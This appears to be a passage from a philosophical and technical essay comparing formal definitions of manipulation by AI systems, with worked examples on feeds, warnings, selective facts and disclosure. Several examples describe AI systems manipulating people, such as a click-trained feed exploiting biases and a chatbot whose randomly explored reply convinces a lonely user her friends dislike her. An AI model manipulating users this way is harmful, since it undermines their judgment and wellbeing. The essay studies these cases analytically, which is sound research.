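Zachary Kenton and colleagues had earlier written a definition of manipulation for language agents, which Carroll and colleagues summarize. The person's response must benefit the system, and the system must cause it by bypassing her deliberation, giving her a faulty mental state or threatening her with repercussions. These three methods correspond to the accounts based on bypassing, trickery and pressure. The definition does not require intent, which makes it easier to apply to software. Kenton and colleagues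 acknowledge that it is too broad, because it could include a story that plays on its readers' emotions.

El-Sayed and colleagues, whose definition concerns the exploitation of biases and the misrepresentation of information, borrow a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby. Manipulation can bypass reason by working outside awareness, or counter it by arousing an emotion or desire that the person notices but that conflicts with her judgment. An error-based model can represent both kinds. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to draw in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

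They also require that the influence be likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of her decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy has to be shown separately.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between process harm and outcome harm. In their view, manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide for herself, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves her worse off. They contrast this view with the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. They call their measure of changes in people's views and behavior "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused some of the change.

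The philosopher Christian Tarsney instead judges individual statements by their effect. By his test, an AI system's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which are better than those in which people usually decide but not perfect. Error-based models use the same kind of benchmark. The test doesn't require an intention or an incentive to manipulate, and it applies whether or not the speaker is honest.

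### Six cases

The formal definitions can disagree with these philosophical accounts, and with each other, about simple examples. The comparison below shows whether each definition counts each case as manipulation. An error-based definition covers influence that works because the person departs from a benchmark. A baseline-based definition covers influence that leaves her beliefs or tastes different from what they would have been without the system. An incentive-based definition covers any system that can raise its reward by influencing her mind, and an intention-based one covers any system that acts in order to change her mind.

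| Case | Error-based | Baseline-based | Incentive-based | Intention-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor changes beliefs by teaching | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A graphic warning discourages smoking | Depends on the benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A feed shows clickbait | Yes | Not if only lasting tastes count | Not if only lasting tastes count | Not if only lasting tastes count |
| A careful reasoner sees selected true facts | No | Yes, unless it compares only average beliefs | Yes | Yes |
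| Random exploration produces a harmful message | Yes, if the message works through an error | Yes | Only if such messages raise the reward | Usually not |
| A system discloses its tactic in advance | Yes, if the tactic still works | Yes, if her tastes change | Yes | Yes |

Only the error-based definition gives the ordinary answer that the tutor does not manipulate the student. Designers can repair the other definitions by listing the beliefs that a system may change or by asking for the student's consent. Klenk's account suggests another repair, checking whether the system's choices depend on the quality of the reasons it gives. A tutor that earns reward when students solve new problems would lose reward by teaching a false rule, so it passes this test. A feed trained on clicks fails, but it fails even when it recommends an excellent film, so the test is better for judging a system than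 for judging any one recommendation.

Carroll and colleagues repeat Blumenthal-Barby's point that graphic warnings are not clearly manipulative even if they tell smokers nothing new. Suppose that a cigarette is worth 1 to a smoker and does harm worth 1.5, but that she counts only half of the harm when deciding whether to smoke. With softmax choice at a precision of 4, she smokes 73% of the time. If she counted the harm in full, she would smoke 12% of the time. A picture that makes her count nine-tenths of the harm lowers the rate to 20%, which is closer to the full-harm benchmark, so an error-based definition does not classify the picture as manipulative. Another analyst could treat her discounting of the harm as a preference. By that benchmark, a picture without new information should change nothing, and the whole fall from 73% to 20% is an error caused by the warning.

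The other definitions count the warning as manipulation whichever analyst is right, because it changes how she feels about smoking and someone chose it to do that. They could allow the warning only by listing permitted effects, and the analysts would then argue about what belongs on the list instead of about the benchmark.

Three of the definitions can miss clickbait because baselines and causal diagrams usually track lasting tastes, which a misleading headline need not change. The modeler can easily fix this by adding the reader's expectation about the story to the model. All three definitions then cover the misleading headline, because it changes that expectation and the feed gains as a result. But an accurate headline also gets clicks by changing what readers expect, so the revised definitions count it as manipulation too. Telling the two headlines apart requires comparing what the reader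 expects with what the story contains, which is an error-based test.

**Selected true facts.** Carroll and colleagues mention someone who wants to keep a person off a plane and tells her about recent crashes, all of them real. An error-based definition counts this as manipulation if she ignores why he chose those facts and so overestimates the danger, but not if she correctly allows for his motive, because she then makes no mistake.

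The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example shows how the other definitions apply to a careful reasoner. The judge's belief in guilt averages 0.3 with or without the investigation, so a baseline that compares averages detects no influence. A baseline that compares the full range of her beliefs does detect it, because the investigation moves her belief from 0.3 to either 0.5 or 0. Under the incentive-based and intention-based definitions, the prosecutor is a manipulator, but so is one whose investigation always reveals the truth, because he also gains by changing the mind of a judge who would otherwise acquit everyone.

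A better comparison is with what a neutral investigator would have revealed. Tarsney's test comes close to this comparison if the judge's semi-ideal conditions include knowing who is guilty. Identical incriminating reports then lead her away from the verdicts she would endorse for the 30 innocent defendants and towards them for the 30 guilty ones. The test captures what is wrong with the outcome, but it would classify half of these reports as manipulative and half as not, though all come from the same scheme. Gorin's account applies to the whole scheme, because the prosecutor chose it without regard to whether it tracked the truth.

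Suppose that a chatbot in training tries an unlikely reply one time in a hundred, and one such reply convinces a lonely user that her friends dislike her. The effect on her is the same as if a schemer had written it, so definitions based on effects count it as manipulation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for intention gives an odd result here because it compares payoffs without accounting for how the system made its choice. If the reply earned the chatbot less reward than some alternative, the formula implies that the chatbot intended nothing by it. If the reply earned the most reward, and only because it upset her, the formula implies that the chatbot intended to upset her, even though the chatbot chose the reply at random.

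An auditor can fix this by checking how often the reply occurs. If it still occurs one time in a hundred when its reward changes, it is an accident, but if it becomes more frequent as the reward rises, training has begun to select it. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* similarly considers only influence that is not accidental, without requiring that anyone intend it. Carroll and colleagues note that, in law, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but need not be in Britain.

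Suppose a video app tells viewers at the start that its opening episodes are meant to make them feel bound to continue. Under the formal definitions, this announcement matters only if it changes what viewers do or feel. Philosophers disagree about such cases. Susser and colleagues would no longer call the influence manipulation, but Klenk still might. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, while one who knows and doesn't assent is being coerced. Neither category fits Janice, who knew what her father was doing and didn't welcome it but could still have gone to New York.

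Covertness can be measured as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alan Strudler's suggestion that manipulation is influence that "has the desired effect only because the person is unaware" of how it works. An experimenter could disclose the tactic to some people and compare their choices with everyone else's:

$$c=\frac{P_{\text{hidden}}-P_{\text{disclosed}}}{P_{\text{hidden}}-P_{\text{benchmark}}}$$

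After five episodes, the viewer with the sunk cost bias keeps watching 88% of the time, compared with her benchmark of 2%. If the announcement lowered that rate to 45%, *c* would be 0.5, and half of the tactic's effect would depend on secrecy. Nagging would score near zero, because it works on people who know what is happening. A regulator could therefore infer from a low score that a disclosure rule would achieve little, but not that the tactic is harmless.

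### Whether a model can represent bypassing reason

Most of the formal models cannot distinguish bypassing reason from misleading it, because they give the probability of each choice but not how the person arrived at it. A softmax chooser who picks the worse option could have misjudged the options, acted on impulse or given up thinking, and the formula assigns the same probability in each case.

The formula can nevertheless distinguish some kinds of influence if the modeler specifies what changes. Pressure changes the actual value of the options. Suppose that refusing to buy the phone is worth 1 to the parent and buying it is worth 0, and that his precision is 4. He buys it 2% of the time. If nagging makes refusal 1.5 worse, he buys it 88% of the time, and buying is now the better option for him. An error-based definition therefore fails to capture pressure unless it measures error against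 what he planned to do beforehand. Allcott and colleagues' model of temptation uses such a benchmark, which is also a natural way to formalize Noggle's claim that people who give in to pressure act against their better judgment.

Trickery changes what the person believes the values to be but not the real values. Bypassing would change the choice without changing the real values or the person's beliefs about them. A model can represent bypassing only if it has at least two parts, a judgment and something else that can determine the choice. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the video feed has both. When the moreishness *p* is 0.9, the viewer's considered judgment determines only one decision in ten. This is close to the literal bypassing that the subliminal Coke message illustrates.

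A causal diagram makes the idea more general. One route runs from the message to the choice through the person's judgment, and another avoids it. The bypass is any change in her choice that remains when her judgment is held at what it would have been without the message. Once Kleinberg and colleagues' viewer has had enough, she judges that the next item isn't worth her time, whether or not it is moreish. But she watches it with probability 0.9 if *p* is 0.9, and never if *p* is 0, so the whole effect avoids her judgment. A misleading thumbnail would get no extra clicks if her judgment of the video stayed where an accurate thumbnail would have put it, so its whole effect goes through her judgment. Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to hold a reader's opinions at their natural value.

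The lie about the visiting parent fits Gorin's objection, because it scores zero for bypassing but is still manipulative. Bypassing is therefore only one way to manipulate a person, so a model also needs a test for false or unfounded judgments.

Nobody observes the judgment directly. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks in a feed, which would test it indirectly. Researchers could do something similar with a chatbot by asking some users to restate its argument in their own words before they choose. If the argument's effect vanished for those users, the effect probably hadn't depended on their considering the argument. Alternatively, they might have found a flaw they had overlooked, which would be evidence of trickery instead.

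Another approach does not require observing the person's reasoning. If she is responding to reasons, her choices should vary with them. Suppose the next episode may be good, worth 1.5 to the viewer, or poor, worth 0, and switching off is worth 1. Before she has watched anything, she watches a good episode 88% of the time and a poor one 2% of the time, a gap of 86 percentage points. After five episodes, sunk costs have added 1.5 to how valuable the next one seems. She now watches a good episode almost every time and a poor one 88% of the time, so the gap has shrunk to 12 points. Her choice now depends very little on whether the episode is worth watching, which is close to what Gorin means by a failure to track reasons.

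By the same measure, the smoking warning makes a person more responsive to reasons. Without the picture, the smoker in the example smokes 73% of the time if the harm is 1.5 and 95% of the time if it is only 0.5. With the picture, he smokes 20% and 90% of the time, so the gap grows from 22 points to 70. The measure can also detect Renzo's case of someone who does the right thing for the wrong reason. An employee who stays in a good pension plan only because it is the default would have stayed in a bad one too. An error-based test would miss this because it considers only the choice she made, which was a good one.

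The measure has limits. A sound argument can also make choices vary less, since someone who learns that a food could kill her will refuse it however well the restaurant cooks it. The measure should therefore compare how much a person's choices vary with how much a well-informed person's would. The analyst also needs evidence of a person's values besides her choices, because a viewer who grew fond of the characters would show the same 12-point gap. Finally, the analyst has to decide which features of an option count as reasons. The warning makes the smoker more responsive to harm but may make her less responsive to the pleasure of smoking, and an analyst who cared equally about both would have to weigh one against the other.
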